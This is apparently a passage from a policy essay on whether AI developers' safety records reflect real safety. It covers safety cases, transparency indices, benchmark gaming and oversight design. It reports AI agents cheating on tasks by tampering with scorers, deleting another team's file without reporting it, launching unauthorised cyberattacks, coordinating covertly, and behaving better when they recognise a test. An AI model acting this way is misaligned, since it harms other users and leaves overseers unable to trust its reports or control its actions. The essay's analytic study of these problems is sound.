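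In a speech to nuclear engineers, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) listed a dozen faults he had found in military safety cases generally, not just the Nimrod's. The safety cases were too long and gave trivial hazards as much space as catastrophic ones. Consultants who might never have seen the equipment wrote them, and sometimes padded them to justify the bill. At the Nimrod's home base, few people knew that its safety case existed. Auditors tended to check how a safety case had been produced rather than whether it was right. A former railway inspector had made the same complaint years earlier, after the Ladbroke Grove train crash, that auditors would "chase paper trails" when they should have been checking what happened on the ground. Pennington describes a butcher whose food safety plan failed in a similar way before an outbreak of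 food poisoning.

Haddon-Cave nevertheless calls safety cases "invaluable". His inquiry concluded that a careful safety case would have revealed the fire risk and saved the aircraft. Hindsight makes that conclusion easier to reach, but there had been a warning in November 2004, when a hot-air duct burst on another Nimrod. He recommended that the armed forces keep safety cases but write them in-house, make them much shorter, and involve the people who fly and repair the aircraft. He also wanted to rename them "risk cases", so that the people writing them would look for dangers instead of arguing that none remained.

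His advice is consistent with the evidence from Gujarat, where outsiders made the records more accurate, because writing an analysis and checking it are different jobs. Insiders should write it because they know best where a system might fail, and outsiders with no stake in the answer should check it. For the Nimrod, consultants and engineers far from the aircraft wrote the analysis, and an adviser failed to check it.

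British regulators have tried to learn from this. An Office for Nuclear Regulation guide for inspectors has an appendix on the Nimrod's faults, and the Military Aviation Authority's *MASSC*, a manual on air safety cases, has a chapter on common pitfalls. It is unclear whether safety cases have since become better at preventing accidents, and there is no experiment on them comparable to the one in Gujarat.

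### Applying the evidence to rare catastrophes

Records did most good in these studies when somebody could measure the outcome independently. Mines have injuries every year, and an engineer can take a second sample of waste water in minutes. For rare catastrophes, this is the hardest condition to meet. Suppose an industry causes one catastrophe every 20 years on average. It would have a 61% chance of a decade without one. If a new rule halved the risk, the chance would rise to 78%. The regulator could therefore learn very little from a decade without a catastrophe about whether the rule had worked.

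Regulators of such industries have to rely on warning signs, such as leaks, near misses and failed tests. These happen more often than major accidents, but someone has to recognise them. Engineers could have acted on the Nimrod's burst duct, but it made little difference.

Surprise checks are easier to transfer. An inspector can arrive unannounced at a nuclear plant or an AI laboratory as easily as at a textile factory, and can ask to see the raw results behind a report. The engineers in Gujarat were repeating a standard measurement, so a large difference from the auditor's reading usually meant that the auditor had been careless or dishonest. But deciding whether a hazard is "tolerable" takes judgement, and competent reviewers may honestly disagree, so a regulator can't fairly cut a reviewer's pay for every disagreement.

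A legislature could also forbid companies to choose their own auditors, but it would need enough qualified auditors to assign. Gujarat had 42 audit firms working in the experiment's first year. A highly specialised industry may have only a handful, and many of their staff may have worked for the companies they would check or hope to do so later. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn about a client, though the evidence on device inspectors suggests that familiarity also has drawbacks. An auditor that doesn't work for the company may still fail to check the evidence, as QinetiQ did when it was advising the ministry, not BAE, and approved reports it hadn't read.

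Penalties that depend on a catastrophe are hard to enforce, because the company, like the collapsed bank in Colliard's model, may be unable to pay. Regulators can instead penalise what checkers find beforehand, such as a false reading, a test that nobody can reproduce or a serious hazard that the company has not fixed. In the second year of the Gujarat experiment, auditors earned less for inaccurate readings whether or not the pollution had made anyone ill.

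## Are the AI developers with the best records also the safest?

No AI developer has yet caused a disaster on the scale that SB 53 addresses, so researchers can't compare developers' records with later losses, as they can for banks. They can instead compare the records with how models behave in tests and with known smaller incidents.

### What the scores for records count

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures only disclosure by developers of foundation models, which are general-purpose models on which companies build products. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, each based on whether the company had disclosed a particular piece of information. Thirty-four of the indicators concern the data, computing power and other resources used to build the model. A developer can earn a point for publishing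 its energy use, however much energy it uses.

IBM scored 95 for transparency, the average was 41, and xAI and the image company Midjourney tied for last place with 14. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, xAI and Midjourney shared no information about the risks of their models or how they reduce them. That is worrying, though it doesn't prove that they do nothing to reduce those risks.

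These scores depend heavily on how much effort companies put into reporting. Wan and colleagues found that companies scored considerably higher when they wrote their own transparency reports and worked with the researchers to improve them. In the 2024 edition, three developers earned roughly half their points with information they had not published before. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 30% of the companies contacted in 2025 agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before. Anthropic did not submit one, so the researchers gathered its information themselves.

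Scores can also change faster than safety probably does. Meta fell from first place in 2023 to last in 2025 among the six companies scored in every edition. Some of the fall may be due to the new and stricter indicators that the researchers introduced that year.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, tries to grade safety itself in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). For the summer edition, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public material and a survey of the companies. Ten indicators concern information sharing. Another eight cover safety frameworks and governance, which outsiders know mostly through company documents. Nine cover current harms, where reviewers can draw on safety test results. The reviewers chose their own weights, so these counts are only a rough guide to how much disclosure matters to a grade.

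Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each. All three got their best marks for information sharing and their worst for existential safety, meaning their plans for keeping control of much more powerful AI. The reviewers looked beyond companies' stated commitments, which the Future of Life Institute calls "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice" because reassuring messages from the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI didn't match their companies' commercial conduct or positions on legislation.

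A third score covers the voluntary safety commitments that 16 companies made to the White House from 2023. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored the companies on what they had publicly disclosed about keeping eight commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, while the average was a little over half. The average for model weight security was only 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. A company might guard its weights well without disclosing how, so a zero is stronger evidence that it disclosed nothing than that its security is poor. Burnat and Davidson cite the study as evidence of widespread partial compliance, which companies reported through their marketing.

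Each of the three scores has a different leader, partly because they cover different companies. But OpenAI ranked first for keeping its White House commitments and only seventh in the 2025 transparency index. As with ESG ratings, a company's standing depends on who scores it and what they count.

### How the models behave

On 1 December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public tracker of its own safety tests. One test measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for example by tampering with the program that scores their work. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

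Across 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The gap between the two Google models is wider than the gap between OpenAI's best model and xAI's. Anthropic's models also vary, with Claude Opus 5 cheating in 14.1% of runs. A single grade for a company hides these differences from customers choosing a model.

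Small gaps between models may be due to chance. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1%, with a plausible range of 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself and has a written conflict-of-interest policy, but Faisal notes that it also sells private tests to AI developers.

Cheating on tasks is only one part of safety, and developers rank differently on other parts. Google's newest models were among the best at resisting indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index of how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones, but a model could score well on it and still cheat on tasks.

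Other tests partly support Gray Swan's order. In July 2026 the research organisation FAR.AI estimated how much an attacker would need to spend to make each of four models help reliably with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack FAR.AI tried, while xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did not. The estimated cost differed more than a hundredfold across the four models.

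OpenAI did less well in a test by the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra attempted unauthorised cyberattacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models. AISI had switched off the filters that normally block such attacks. A company's newer model can therefore behave worse than its older ones, even if the company's framework and governance haven't changed.

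### Comparing the rankings

Gray Swan's cheating test includes models from at least five of the companies that the Future of Life Institute graded. The table uses the lowest cheating rate reported for each company. The test's four open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, cheated in 16.6 to 44.1% of runs. One is from the Chinese developer Z.ai, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

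| Company | Future of Life Institute grade and score, July 2026 | Place among 13 companies in the 2025 transparency index | Lowest reported cheating rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | 4th | 4.1% |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | 7th | 0.8% |
| Google | C (2.01) | 5th | 8.0% |
| Z.ai | D− (0.88) | Not scored | 16.6–44.1% |
| xAI | F (0.65) | Joint last | 50.9% |

The Future of Life Institute's order is nearly the same as the order for cheating, with only OpenAI and Anthropic swapped. A rank correlation expresses this agreement as a number. It is 1 if two rankings are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. The formula is

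r = 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of companies and d is the difference between a company's places in the two rankings. Here Σd² is 2 and n is 5, so r is 0.90.

With only five companies, a correlation of 0.90 is not statistically significant by the usual standard. Five companies can be ranked in 120 different orders, and ten of those would give a correlation at least that strong in one direction or the other. Chance alone would therefore produce such a correlation about 8% of the time, and researchers usually require less than 5%.

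A sixth company would help only a little. Six companies can be ranked in 720 orders, of which 24 (3.3%) give a correlation of at least 0.89 in either direction. The next lower possible value, 0.83, is not significant at the 5% level, because 42 orders (5.8%) give a correlation at least that strong. The correlation would therefore have to reach about 0.89, and the test would usually miss a real but moderate link between records and safety.

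The result also depends on which model represents each company. If Gemini 3.8 Flash represents Google, Google drops from third to last on cheating and the correlation falls from 0.90 to 0.60. The transparency index and the cheating test have a correlation of 0.40 across the four companies ranked on both, but with so few companies even perfect agreement would not be statistically significant.

Across all nine companies, the Future of Life Institute's grades for information sharing and for current harms have a rank correlation of about 0.82, which is unlikely to be due to chance. But the same seven people gave both sets of grades, and a reviewer who admires a company's openness may judge its conduct more kindly. Berg and colleagues found a similar tendency among ESG rating agencies. Meta is the clearest exception to this correlation. It ranked fourth for information sharing but got a D− for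 current harms, below the C− of Z.ai and Alibaba, which disclosed less.

One point in favour of the grades is that they can't simply reflect the cheating results. The reviewers' evidence ended on 3 June 2026, and Gray Swan published its reports on GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon in November.

### Why reporting incidents can make a company look worse

Incident reports can be misleading evidence of safety, because the number a company reports depends on how many incidents occur, how many it notices and how many of those it discloses. Suppose company A has 20 incidents, notices 16 and reports all of those, while company B has 40, notices 8 and reports 4. B has twice as many incidents, but A looks four times as dangerous to anyone who counts the reports. This disclosure penalty arises because A monitors its systems well and is honest about what it finds.

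Documentation choices that improve a company's record on one measure can hurt it on another. Publishing more improves its place in the transparency index but raises its incident count.

OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by mid-October 2026, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune. That total can't show whether OpenAI is more dangerous than a developer that has published two cases. GPT-6.2 Astra's low cheating rate on Gray Swan's test doesn't contradict OpenAI's incidents, because the model came out months after most of them.

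AISI refers to recent incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in which models carried out unauthorised cyber activity during testing. It cites the companies' own accounts for OpenAI and Anthropic, and a news report for Meta. It mentions no such incidents at xAI. A lack of reports from xAI would be weak evidence of safety, since the Future of Life Institute found no evidence that the company has a meaningful safety team, and a company without one is likely to notice fewer incidents.

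OpenAI's disclosures were incomplete and sometimes slow. Faisal reports that Hugging Face revealed the July attack on its servers on 16 July, five days before OpenAI confirmed that its agents were responsible. *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that more details emerged in August about how the agents had communicated and worked together before the attack. By then, members of Congress were demanding urgent action.

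OpenAI also let outsiders investigate. Two employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI's premises. They published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI redacted parts of the report, but METR states that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. The public learned much more about the agents' misconduct from the report than it would have if OpenAI had kept investigators out.

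In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not learn of the breach until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. Anyone comparing developers' incidents in the months between would have missed it.

Incidents that victims discover could correct some of this bias. If victims found ten break-ins by one developer's agents, and the developer had already reported eight of them, its reports of other incidents would probably be fairly complete. If it had reported only one, a short list of incidents would not be good evidence that its agents were safe. This check works only for harms visible outside the company, so it would not reveal an agent that switched off its own monitoring inside the laboratory.

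### What happens after an outsider finds a problem

How a company responds to adverse findings may be a better guide to its safety than how many there are. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, examined 449 evaluation reports from March 2023 to August 2026 by government institutes, academics and independent testing organisations. The reports contained 1,120 findings about frontier models. The researchers classed 211 of these as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible hazard under developers' own safety frameworks.

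Of the 211 findings, 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk. For 154 of those (86%), the researchers found no specific and proportionate public response from the company. A response counted only if it was a particular remedy, such as a new safeguard or a change to the model, that the company publicly linked to the finding. The researchers found some effect on government policy for 40 of the 211 findings, but only one case of binding action.

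The study also measures records, in this case records of repairs, so it does not show that companies ignored 86% of serious warnings. It could not distinguish a developer that fixed everything without publishing it from one that fixed nothing. A developer that learns how its safeguards can be broken may fix the weakness quietly to avoid advertising the method, or include the fix in a new model without mentioning who found the problem.

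Even so, the figure shows that a regulator or customer who reads a critical evaluation usually can't tell from public documents whether the problem still exists. The totals also combine many companies, so they can't show whether developers with better transparency scores fix more of the problems that others find.

### Employers that decided an audit law did not cover them

An older AI law shows what can happen when firms decide for themselves whether they need a record. New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, covers software that helps employers choose whom to hire or promote. An employer that uses this software must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year, and must publish a summary of the results. The auditor compares how often the software favours people of different sexes and ethnic groups.

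The law covers only software that substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and in practice each employer decides whether its software does. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators look for the required documents from 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices telling applicants about the software.

Outsiders can't tell whether an employer with no published audit uses no such software, has decided that the law doesn't apply, or is breaking it. An employer whose audit reveals bias has an incentive to decide that the law doesn't cover its software, because publishing the result could invite a discrimination lawsuit. Published audits may therefore show less bias than is typical of the software employers use.

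New York State's comptroller reported in December 2025 that New York City's enforcement agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

Frontier developers have less room to claim that a law doesn't cover them, since computing power and revenue are easier to check than the role of a hiring tool. But they still make similar judgements when applying the rules, such as whether an episode counts as a reportable incident.

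### Which kind of selection is visible so far?

Among the five companies in the table, those with higher grades tend to do better in tests of behaviour, mainly because xAI and Z.ai do badly on both measures. The figures can't reliably separate Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. If good records favoured the more dangerous developers, companies with higher grades should do worse in the tests, so the pattern is weak evidence against the reversal in Frankel and Kartik's model. It fits a positive correlation between safety and documentation skill.

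There is also little sign yet that records affect which firms grow or escape scrutiny. The US Department of Defense excluded Anthropic, the company with the highest safety grade, because of a dispute over contract terms. California sued OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack, which would have attracted attention however well OpenAI had written its framework. Nobody has yet shown that a developer won customers or avoided an inspection because its documents made it look safer than it was.

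There is more evidence that firms can escape scrutiny by producing no record. New York employers did so by not publishing audits, and an AI developer can do so by not looking for incidents or not reporting them. Withholding a record takes no documentation skill, and a regulator who reads only what firms submit will not notice the omission.

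## Do evaluations of AI models escape the problem?

An evaluation's result depends on what the model does, which a company can't change with better prose, so evaluations seem more trustworthy than safety frameworks. But the result also depends on the choice of test, the version of the model and the amount of effort, and someone has to decide which results to publish. When the developer makes these decisions, it can influence the published score, as it can its other records. Scores can also be commercially valuable. According to *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026), AI companies use coding scores to promote new models, and their customers use the same scores to choose which tools to buy.

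Suppose two models are equally good overall, and each beats the other on five of ten tests. Each developer can publish only its five wins and appear to be ahead, even though every figure is accurate. Differences in how companies run a test can also mislead customers. In September 2026, Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic released models in the same week. Marie (2026) noted in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* that the published scores made Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 look better at coding than OpenAI's GPT-6 and far better than Anthropic's Fable 5.1. He did not accept that conclusion, because companies often disclose very little about the prompts, tools and methods used to produce such scores.

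Outsiders can seldom check evaluation results. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) examined 49,865 pairings of a model with a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) and found that 98.2% of them had scores from only one party. Both developers and outsiders had reported scores for 180 pairings. On average, outsiders reported 16.6% of the basic details needed to repeat the test, and developers reported none.

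Some evidence suggests that selective reporting has not much distorted overall estimates of models' abilities. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimated these abilities twice, once from benchmarks on which a leading developer had published a score and once from benchmarks on which none had. If developers were training for the first group or publishing only their best results, their models should have looked better on those benchmarks. The difference was not statistically significant. The test is crude because a single published score put a benchmark in the first group, and it could miss a distortion that affected only one company or one launch.

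When a test looks for dangerous abilities, the developer benefits from a low score and so is tempted to test less thoroughly. Suppose a model completes a dangerous task in 5% of attempts. A tester who allows one attempt has a 5% chance of seeing a success, while one who allows 20 independent attempts has a 64% chance. Both could report their results honestly, but a reader who didn't know the number of attempts would draw very different conclusions from their reports.

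*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, calls for developers to state whether they tried other test conditions and to publish those results. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared developers' reports with the standard and found that the reports varied considerably. It recommends that developers state in advance what evidence would indicate a substantial rise in risk, which would make it harder to explain away a bad result. Developers may have good reason to leave some details out, because publishing a sample question about a biological weapon could itself be dangerous.

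### Meta's Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena

The best-documented case of selective reporting involves Chatbot Arena, a website run by LMArena and now called Arena. A visitor types a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into a score for each model.

When Meta launched its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it announced that an "experimental chat version" of one of them, Maverick, had scored 1417 on LMArena (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi). It ranked second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. The version that Meta released to the public ranked 32nd, The Decoder (2025) reported a few days after the launch.

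Meta had labelled the model as experimental, but many users assumed it was the one they could download. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the votes, which showed that the experimental version gave longer and more engaging answers. LMArena also said, in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), that Meta should have made clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to voters. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) quotes Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, as admitting that the "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. The fall of 30 places exaggerates the difference in quality, because many models on the site had nearly equal scores.

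Meta had also been able to choose among many versions. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta had tested 27 private variants on the main site in March 2025, and 16 more on a section for models that interpret images. A company that tests many variants and publishes only the best tends to publish a lucky score. To show this, the researchers submitted the same model twice under different names, and it scored 1052 and 1069. Four other models ranked between the two entries. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so the gap was probably due to chance. With 27 identical models and the same margin of error, the best score would on average be about 20 points too high.

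Choosing between versions that differ can raise a score more. Singh and colleagues also submitted two variants of a larger model, both of which had done well in internal tests. The variants scored 1059 and 1097, and nine other models ranked between them.

A company can also train its model for the test. Singh and colleagues trained a model on different mixtures of data and measured how often it won on ArenaHard, a benchmark that closely tracks Arena's rankings. It won 23.5% of the time with no Arena data and 49.9% with 70% Arena data, but the gains on other tasks were limited. Holmstrom and Milgrom describe this kind of incentive effect.

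Several of the researchers work for Cohere, an AI company that competes on LMArena. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* replied that all developers may test several variants, and that any bias from picking a lucky one fades quickly as new votes come in. New votes do correct for luck, but they don't remove the advantage of a version designed to please voters, and they can't correct the score of a version that the public never gets. On the first point, Singh and colleagues found no private tests by academic laboratories and suspected that only some developers had known they were possible.

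The rules are now stricter. Under the policy Arena published in April 2026, a developer that wants an early score must confirm in writing that the model is identical to the one it will release. Arena removes the model from the rankings if the two differ. It also marks a score as preliminary until enough people have voted since the release, and a developer can't stop a test of a public model once it has begun. These rules would probably have prevented the confusion over Maverick. But developers may still test several unreleased variants and see the results privately. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to limit the number of variants, for example to three at a time, and to publish every score.

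Benchmarks with fixed questions have a different weakness, because the answers can leak into a model's training data. Ganhotra cites this as one of the problems that led OpenAI to retire SWE-bench Verified, a well-known coding benchmark, in February 2026, after releasing it in August 2024. He argues that every leaderboard should come with an audit trail, including checks for leaked answers and a second score on a cleaner set of questions.

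Maverick's score did not mislead people for long, because anyone could download the released model and compare it. A regulator cannot make this check when it reads a developer's private test of a model that only the developer's staff use.

### When a model recognises the test

Even an honest tester with full access may get a misleading score if the model behaves differently under test. Recent models more often show signs of knowing that they are being tested. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra (the document describing the model's tests and behaviour at release) reported more such signs in November 2026, according to Mowshowitz. The UK AI Security Institute found in October 2026 that newer Claude models attempted fewer unauthorised attacks in a simulation than an older one, and more often stated that they were being tested. The newer models may be safer, or they may be better at recognising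 simulations, and testers can't tell which from the score alone.

A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Let q be the share of real situations in which a model would misbehave, and r the share of tests that it recognises. If it always behaves well when it recognises a test, the tester will see misbehaviour at a rate of

q(1 − r).

Suppose q is 10%. If the model recognises half of the tests, it misbehaves in 5% of them. A successor that recognises 90% misbehaves in only 1%. It looks five times as safe, although it would misbehave just as often in use. The developer's record can improve in this way without anyone at the company intending it. For the same reason, comparing two developers' models on the same test is fair only if both models recognise it about equally often.

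The assumption that a model always behaves well when it recognises a test is extreme. A model may remark that a situation looks artificial and then do what it would have done anyway. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, describes an August 2026 study by Transluce, a nonprofit AI laboratory, which gave models the same tasks but varied who seemed to be asking. The models tended to answer more cautiously when the person appeared to work for an AI company, though the effects were small on average. Older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person, but Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that this is no longer visible in newer models. Testers may therefore find it harder to estimate r just as it becomes more important.

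UK AISI has met this difficulty in its own work. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside an AI company, and found no confirmed case. UK AISI calls such evidence encouraging but warns that its method might miss a sophisticated model that attempts sabotage only when confident of success. It is still working on how to measure models' awareness of being tested and how to reduce the effects of that awareness.

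A bad result in a realistic test is less ambiguous than a good one, because misbehaviour shows that the model can misbehave, whereas good behaviour may only mean that it detected the test. The exception is when a model misbehaves because it treats everything in the test as unreal.

Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who audits AI companies, told Krywko that auditors need to sample a model's behaviour when it doesn't detect that it is being watched. Steinhardt objects that checking a random sample of real conversations doesn't let anyone anticipate new problems. Such a sample shows how a model behaves in ordinary work but may miss rare dangerous situations, so artificial tests remain necessary.

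### Solving the problems that leaders can see

A more basic objection to relying on tests is that they cover only dangers somebody has thought to test for. In November 2025 Wei Dai, a computer scientist who writes about AI safety, argued that progress on well-understood dangers could even do harm. He calls a safety problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can understand it, and illegible if it is obscure or hard to grasp.

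Dai argues that leaders are unlikely to release a model while a problem they understand remains unsolved. Solving that problem gives them less reason to wait, so they release the model sooner, leaving less time to solve the problems they can't see. He concludes that, for someone trying to prevent a catastrophe that could end or permanently cripple civilisation, work on highly legible problems has little or even negative value. He considers making an illegible problem legible almost as good as solving it, because leaders will then wait for a solution.

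Suppose a model has one visible problem and one hidden one, and the hidden one has a 10% chance of being solved each year. Researchers would normally solve the visible problem in five years, but extra effort would cut this to two. The table compares leaders who wait until the visible problem is solved with leaders who release the model after two years whether or not it is solved.

| Leaders' policy | Work on the visible problem | Release after | Visible problem solved by release | Chance that the hidden problem is solved by release |
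|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for a solution | Normal | 5 years | Yes | 41% |
| Wait for a solution | Extra | 2 years | Yes | 19% |
| Release regardless | Normal | 2 years | No | 19% |
| Release regardless | Extra | 2 years | Yes | 19% |

Extra work on the visible problem more than halves the chance that researchers solve the hidden one in time if leaders delay release until the visible problem is fixed, but doesn't reduce that chance if they don't wait. Dai's conclusion therefore depends on how much visible problems delay a release. Leaders may go ahead despite them, especially if a rival is close behind. The Belfer Center's study found few specific public remedies for the problems that outsiders had reported.

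Even when leaders wait, work on visible problems isn't always harmful. If a visible problem is likely to cause a catastrophe, and leaders might wrongly think they have solved it, a better solution could be worth some lost time.

One of several people who replied to Dai distrusted any argument that researchers should avoid doing something good because other people will respond badly to it. He thought it better to tackle the bad response directly. Dai answered that a common argument against making AI more capable has the same form, since a more capable model also does harm only if someone releases it too early or fails to secure it. The critic also worried that work on legible problems often makes the illegible ones worse. His main example was reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. He didn't explain how this makes illegible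 problems worse, but a model trained this way might learn to hide faults from the people rating it.

Work on legible problems can also help with illegible ones. Dai attributes a version of this objection to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who thought that getting today's models to behave as intended was practice for controlling much more capable ones. Dai would ask whether some less legible problems would be safer and more valuable to work on.

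Another person replied that the central idea was familiar. Buck Shlegeris, who works on AI safety, had explained in a 2023 talk how he chooses projects. He imagines a company about to build a very powerful system, with less careful rivals not far behind, and asks what research would improve its plans. On one reading of the talk, this means looking for problems that companies aren't working on yet but will recognise by the time they need a solution. That advice is useful whether or not work on visible problems does any harm.

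Illegible problems can become legible. Government reports and developers' own system cards now describe models' awareness of being tested, so leaders can hardly miss it. One reply to Dai suggested that the most important illegible problem may be that decision-makers don't realise they shouldn't rely only on the problems they can see. A leader who understood this would not treat passing every test as sufficient reason to release a model.

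Regulation can make the danger Dai describes more likely, because a law determines which problems a company must show it has dealt with. SB 53 names four kinds of catastrophic risk. A developer that passes its tests for all four has evidence to show the state, its customers and its board, and a researcher worried about a fifth kind has to argue against a record that looks complete. But the law also forces less careful developers to consider four dangers they might otherwise have ignored. No study measures which effect is larger.

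### What happens when AI does the paperwork

AI is also changing the cost of records. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, from the Institute for Law & AI, argues that AI systems will do much of the work of complying with regulation, and so reduce the conflict between safety and innovation. California estimated that companies would spend about $55 billion on initial compliance with its consumer privacy law. An AI agent could take over many compliance tasks, such as running standard safety tests, watching for incidents, writing required reports and answering regulators' questions. It could not guard a data centre or shorten a compulsory waiting period, and some tests need people to attack the model.

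Small companies would gain most from this. The Institute suggests going further and writing laws that take effect only once compliance is cheap. In its example, a law about models that could help someone make a pathogen would take effect one month after an official found that a suitable automated test existed. The test would have to wrongly flag at most 1% of harmless models, miss at most 1% of dangerous ones, and cost at most $10,000 per model. This condition protects companies from a premature rule, but the public may be at risk if dangerous models are developed before a suitable test exists.

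Vaccari's model of AI-assisted applications suggests that cheaper compliance can also make records less useful for telling firms apart. Suppose a good report is worth $3 million to a developer. Running the tests would cost a careless developer $4 million, and paying experts to invent convincing results would cost $3.5 million, so it does neither. If AI cuts the cost of inventing results to $200,000, the careless developer gains by doing so unless the expected cost of being caught exceeds $2.8 million. Only the risk of being caught now deters it, because inventing the results no longer costs more than the report is worth.

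AI may also reduce the cost of real testing. If the cost fell to $100,000, the careless developer would do better to run the tests than to invent results, though it might still invent them if it expected to fail. Automation is therefore most likely to help where it makes tests cheap and a regulator can repeat them, and least likely where it only produces more text.

The Institute also proposes rewarding companies that use approved compliance software, for example with fewer inspections or a legal presumption that they have complied. It would deny this protection to any company that gave the software incomplete or misleading information. But regulators would have to discover the deception first, and they would be less likely to catch a company they inspected less often.

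### Can AI judge the records?

Regulators could use AI to read the growing number of documents. *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI does this for the EU AI Act's rules on high-risk systems, such as software that scores loan applicants or supervises exams. It cites estimates that assessing one such system can take up to two and a half days and cost €7,500.

Companies rarely publish this kind of documentation, so Marino and colleagues had an inexpensive OpenAI model, GPT-4.1 mini, write 120 extracts about imaginary systems. For some extracts, they told it to describe a system that broke a particular article of the Act. Three people with legal training then read each extract and rated, from 1 to 5, how likely the system was to comply. They also rated how plausible the extract was as something a large company might give its assessor, and the median rating was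 4.

That is the closest available evidence for the worry that firms can produce convincing documents cheaply. A small, already outdated model could write convincing extracts from technical files for products that did not exist. However, the extracts were short and covered one article each, and nobody tested whether a complete file would still convince an inspector who asked questions about it. The researchers also needed legal experts to help refine their instructions, because simpler ones had produced obvious and unrealistic violations.

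Ten AI models then rated the same extracts for compliance. The best, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, came within one point of the median human rating on 113 of the 120 extracts. Its agreement with the lawyers was 0.863, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The lawyers often disagreed with one another, and rated one extract about credit scoring 1, 5 and 5. An AI model could therefore help an understaffed regulator find the documents that need attention.

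The choice of model made a large difference. OpenAI's o3-mini rated 54.2% of the extracts higher than the human median and only 1.7% lower. When the researchers told GPT-4o, another lenient model, to be harsh and critical, it became less lenient, but its ratings became less accurate in other ways. All ten models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may well do better.

Marino and colleagues warn that developers could try to game an AI assessor by tailoring their documents to it. A company with access to the same assessor could keep redrafting until its file passed, much as Meta could test 27 variants and publish one. If each draft of an inadequate file had an independent 30% chance of passing by mistake, there would be an 83% chance that at least one of five drafts passed.

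More accurate assessors would not solve the main difficulty. The lawyers gave the top compliance rating 111 times out of 360. Their task was to judge the descriptions, so they were right to do so if the extracts described systems that met the law. But none of the systems existed, and no reader, human or AI, could have discovered that from the documents alone.

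## How should frontier AI oversight be designed so that records do not displace safety?

Legislators who want someone to check more than developers' documents have to decide who does the checking, what they examine, which findings have consequences and how much paperwork to require.

### Who should choose and pay the auditor?

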